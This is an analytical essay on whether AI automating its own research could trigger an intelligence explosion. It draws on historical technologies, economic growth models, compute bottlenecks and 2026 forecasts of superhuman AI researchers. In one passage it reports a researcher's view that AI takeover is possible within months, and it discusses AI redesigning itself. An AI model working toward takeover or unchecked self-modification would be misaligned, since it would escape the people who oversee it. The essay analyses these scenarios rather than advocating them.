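Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 burned coal to pump water out of a coal mine in the English Midlands, which helped miners reach more of the engine's fuel. In 1775 the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine that could bore an accurate cylinder, which James Watt needed for his more efficient engine. One of Watt's first engines then blew air into Wilkinson's blast furnace, which made the iron for such machines. Around 1800 the London toolmaker Henry Maudslay used lathes to cut unusually accurate screws, and used the screws to build better lathes.

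Chips are the closest comparison with AI. In 1971 Intel's engineers drew the 2,300 transistors of the 4004 processor by hand. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have 208 billion, which would take 6,600 years to draw at one per second, so engineers rely on design software that runs on earlier chips. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias argued that computers do more of this work with each generation of chips, and that the big change will come when people are no longer involved.

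All of these technologies improved at a fairly ordinary pace. Newcomen's engine turned less than 1% of the energy in its coal into useful work, and the best coal power stations now manage about 45%. Efficiency has therefore doubled six or seven times in three centuries, and it can barely double once more. Chips improved much faster, but the time it took to double the number of transistors on a chip stayed at about two years rather than getting shorter and shorter.

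A feedback loop can amplify improvements without making them grow forever. Suppose a tool becomes 10% better, which makes the next version 5% better than it would have been, and the one after that 2.5% better. If the effects keep halving, they add up to about 20%. If each effect were instead 1.2 times as large as the last, the total would grow without limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this kind of ratio a reproduction number, as in an epidemic, and shows that it could pass 1 before anyone sees AI progress accelerate. Progress can also be very fast while the ratio is below 1.

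Steam engines made coal and iron cheaper, but people still had to invent better engines, and an engine that was twice as good did not double the number of engineers.

### The research effort behind Moore's law

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much human effort such progress takes. For chips, they calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. The number of transistors on a chip had grown by about 35% a year since 1971, but sustaining that rate in 2014 took 18 times as many effective researchers as in 1971. Each effective researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by 6.8% a year.

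They found similar declines in research on crops and medicine. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years. Moore's law may look steadier than the underlying technology was, because chip makers planned around it and hired as many researchers as they needed to keep it going.

Economists usually describe this with a model in which research input R improves a technology A:

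growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's efforts. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. When growth is steady, the extra research exactly offsets the extra difficulty, so

λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R.

The number of transistors on a chip grew 35% a year while research effort grew 6.8% a year, so each doubling of research effort came with roughly five doublings in the number of transistors.

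If AI does all the research, R grows in step with A and the growth rate becomes A^(λ − β). This rate rises over time if λ/β is above 1 and falls if λ/β is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year.

| β | λ/β | Each doubling takes, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
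| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.15 | 42 months | 20 years |

In the first row, the technology becomes infinitely good after about 15 years. Real technologies hit physical limits long before that, but the calculation shows that a loop can pass the threshold and still take years to produce dramatic improvement. If the first doubling took a month, the same loop would take only 15 months.

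In this model, chip progress never became explosive because research effort (R) didn't grow in step with the technology (A). Chips improved more than a million-fold while research effort grew 18-fold, because most of that effort came from people. Poor returns to research don't explain the lack of an explosion, since the ratio of 5 for chips is far above the threshold.

Returns are much worse in most other fields. For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3 when λ is 1, a ratio of only a third. If that applied to AI, progress would slow even after AI had taken over all the research. It therefore matters a great deal whether AI software is more like chips or the rest of the economy.

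### Estimates for AI software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to answer this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by asking what would happen if AI could do all AI research but the supply of chips stayed fixed. Their key quantity, r, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and it plays the same role as λ/β.

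They explain it with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers it has doubled its efficiency, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months, and progress is slowing. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half. Should every later doubling also take 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

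2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months.

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. What matters is whether the difficulty grows faster than the number of AI researchers.

Eth and Davidson based their estimates of r mainly on studies by Epoch AI that compare growth in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimization) | 1.1 |
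| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| AI chips, 2006–2022 | about 5 |

They give image recognition the most weight, and mention preliminary work suggesting that language models do at least as well. They then raise the estimate to between 1 and 4, because it leaves out better post-training and new abilities, each of which might double it. Finally, they lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power and the imagined AI would not.

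On a logarithmic scale, the middle of that last range is exactly 1. Eth and Davidson consider a software explosion reasonably likely, but their numbers fit a slowdown about equally well. The adjustments are guesses, and they are larger than the distance from the threshold. The image-recognition study measured how efficiently people could train a model, but the number of AI researchers that a fixed supply of chips can run depends on how efficiently a trained model runs.

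Self-improvement could be fast for a while even if it is slowing down. The computing power used to train a frontier model can then run a huge number of copies of it. Eth and Davidson guess that this extra labour could cut the doubling time of software from about six months to a month or two. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which gives a 30-fold improvement in under a year. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

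These timings assume that λ is 1, so that a thousand copies do a thousand times as much useful research as one. If λ is 0.6, the second doubling takes 36 days instead of 41 in the slow case and 23 instead of 19 in the fast one. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026), Ramez Naam argues that adding AI agents brings steeply diminishing returns. He reports that extra agents help to finish many tasks sooner, but that their contribution to solving harder problems quickly shrinks as more are added. He admits that there are few experiments to go on, and extending them to a billion agents is a very long extrapolation. Still, this is a good objection to simply counting copies, though it applies less to improvements that make each agent faster or more capable.

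### How strong the loop is now

Waiting for full automation isn't necessary if one can measure how much today's AI helps. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as people or chips. In their model it requires

a × b × c > 1,

where a is the return to research (the ratio λ/β again), b is how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable, and c is how much capability rises as compute efficiency improves.

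They assume that compute efficiency, research staff and compute for experiments all grow about threefold a year, which gives a return to research of 1. They set c at 6.5, the approximate number of points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index when training compute is multiplied by e (about 2.7). So b has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that one more point on the index would have to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

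The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them four times as productive. If that was true and all of the gain came with those 16 points, then each point was worth

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%.

On these numbers, the loop's strength is 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, so it would need to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and a lower figure would make the loop even weaker.

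*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) uses the same model but finds a much larger gap, concluding that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. If the other numbers stayed the same, that would mean the 16 points had made researchers only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. This is plausible for the period before the summer of 2026, when technical workers told METR that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Naam also argues that there was no sign of acceleration. He wrote in September, before METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, so this argument now looks weaker for Anthropic, though it still fits the index for the whole field.

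Both calculations average over a long period, so they may understate how strong the loop is now. Suppose AI gave researchers no help during the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight. The average would still be 9% a point, but the recent figure would be 4^(1/8) − 1, or 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the figure has probably been rising.

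The threshold is also uncertain. If compute efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. But combined with fivefold growth in training compute, that would raise the index by about 25 points a year, and it has risen by only 14. Lowering c to fit the actual trend puts the threshold back at 13%. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. That means research effort is growing faster than the rate used in the calculation, which lowers the return to research and raises the threshold.

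Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. That seems right. The evidence makes it somewhat more likely than not that the self-improvement loop was too weak to sustain itself in early 2026, but we can infer little from it about 2027.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted another economic model and found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people who expect one also assume that ideas get harder to find. Ideas also got harder to find in chip research, where the ratio was still about 5.

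### Computing power for experiments

The most important dispute is over how much a shortage of computing power for testing ideas would slow AI researchers. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, gives the example of the Los Alamos physicists, who would not have built an atomic bomb in half the time by thinking twice as fast, because factories still had to produce the uranium and plutonium.

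Economists express the question as an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If labour L and experiment compute E start with equal weight, research output is

(½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

The table shows what happens if labour increases and the compute for experiments stays the same.

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with a million times the labour |
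|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy to substitute) | 30 times | 250,000 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 2 times | 2 times |

In the last row, unlimited AI labour can never do more than double the output, so the loop can't run away without more chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at whether the companies switched from researchers to chips when chips became relatively cheaper. Their basic model suggests that labour and compute are easy to substitute. Their second model, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, suggests that they are hard to substitute. Data from only four companies can't settle which assumption is right, and Cunningham and colleagues call the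 findings inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could find ways around a shortage of chips. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers could experiment on smaller models, since OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on improvements that need little computing power, such as better prompts and tools.

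The argument about cheaper experiments works only if a small experiment remains informative. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest improvements show their full value only at scale is a reason to doubt this. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until someone builds more chips.

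If METR is right about Anthropic, though, the strictest version of the bottleneck is probably wrong. If half of the company's earlier progress came from training compute and half from better efficiency, efficiency would have to improve 2.6 times as fast for AI assistance to raise the overall pace 1.8-fold. That exceeds the twofold ceiling in the last row of the table, though a growing supply of chips for experiments may account for some of the difference. At the low end of METR's range, where the pace rose only 1.3-fold, the required improvement is below the ceiling.

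A milder bottleneck is still very likely. In the middle row, research labour has to rise ninefold to double the overall pace, 49-fold to quadruple it and 225-fold to increase it eightfold. Moving from a twofold to a fourfold speed-up, and then to an eightfold one, therefore requires about five times as much labour at each step, though Linch suggests that both steps may come soon.

### Limits that would remain after automation

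AI may speed up one part of its own development much more than the rest. The slower parts would then limit overall progress, as the work that people still do limits it now. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until a part that AI can't improve holds it back.

They also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI could improve quickly at optimizing code and solving checkable problems, which is enough to sustain the loop, while improving slowly at management or medicine. Benchmark scores would then soar while the economy changed much less. AI's recent record gives this scenario some support, since the largest gains have been in mathematics and programming.

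Data could be one cause of such a split. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can't practise work in the physical world as easily as it practises mathematics. To learn such work, it would probably need a new method that learns from far fewer examples. Automated researchers might find one, but no one knows how soon.

Each cycle also takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capability can't become infinite at a fixed date unless the time per cycle shrinks rapidly towards zero. Suppose every cycle takes three months, and successive cycles multiply capability by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on. Capability then grows faster than exponentially but is still finite at every date. Developers could shorten their training runs, but not a legally required wait or a slow safety test.

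Some feedback loops outside the laboratory can counter diminishing returns. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data to improve it further. Eth and Davidson deliberately leave this loop out, and Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their calculation because it works more slowly. With this extra investment, an acceleration too weak to sustain itself on fixed hardware might still continue for years, as long as customers and investors kept paying.

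### The forecasts of November 2026

Several forecasters changed their minds after METR reported on Anthropic. The best known are at the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* described an intelligence explosion in that year. All of the project's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

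They calculate that Anthropic is now progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%. They used several methods to work out what this implies.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold figure | February 2027 |
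| Extending the trend in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in help per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much research Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |

At least three of these methods extend recent trends without including any further speed-up from automation, so a forecast of 2027 or 2028 doesn't depend on a self-sustaining loop. The loop matters more for what happens afterwards.

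The methods agree fairly well, but mostly because they use the same evidence from Anthropic. The February date is the least convincing because the model gave the present situation almost no chance, so the few runs that match it may do so for the wrong reasons. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

The group's forecasts have moved back and forth. In December 2025, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. By April 2026 he expected AI to replace human programmers by mid-2028 instead of late 2029 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The group's August forecasts were only slightly shorter, and Kokotajlo then gave the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 (Lifland,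 Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The milestones differ, but changes this large within a year show how sensitive such forecasts are to a few new measurements. They also suggest that the group responds to evidence in both directions.

Others moved in the same direction. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting and others should have changed their minds months earlier, since the companies had already described much of what METR confirmed.

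### Where the historical comparisons fail

Sceptics usually compare AI with technologies in which the same progress took more and more effort. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of chess, where each increase in computing power produces a smaller increase in skill than the last. The post replies to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. If the speed of improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence after time T is roughly T × log T, which grows slightly faster than a straight line.

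This disproves Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it doesn't show that designing AI is like playing chess, which has the lowest returns of any field in Eth and Davidson's table. The comparison with Moore's law is also weaker than it looks, because people did the research that improved chips. The steady progress of chips is therefore little evidence of what would have happened if chips had done that research themselves.

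People who expect an intelligence explosion tend to look for cases in which the process of improvement itself changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), points out that evolution built the human brain and the brain then invented science, but scientists could not use what they learned to redesign their own brains. An AI could rewrite the equivalent part of itself. He expected this to produce an enormous jump within weeks or even hours. Today's AI improves much more slowly, partly because changing a model means testing ideas and training it again on thousands of chips.

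According to Noahpinion, Patel prefers a comparison with mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a famous open problem. He thinks AI research similarly has many fairly easy discoveries that someone persistent enough could find. The comparison works well for writing faster code, where a computer can check the result in seconds. It works less well for new pretraining methods, because a proof costs little to check and a large training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

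None of these comparisons includes a technology that did all of its own research. Until AI does nearly all of AI research, the record of chips and other technologies is a reasonable guide, because people still limit the pace. After that, the record would be a poor guide to how much research gets done, but it would still help show how other limits take over when one is removed. Once steam pumps had cleared the water from deep mines, ventilation and haulage limited how much coal came out. Automated AI researchers would likewise have to wait for experiments, data and new chips.
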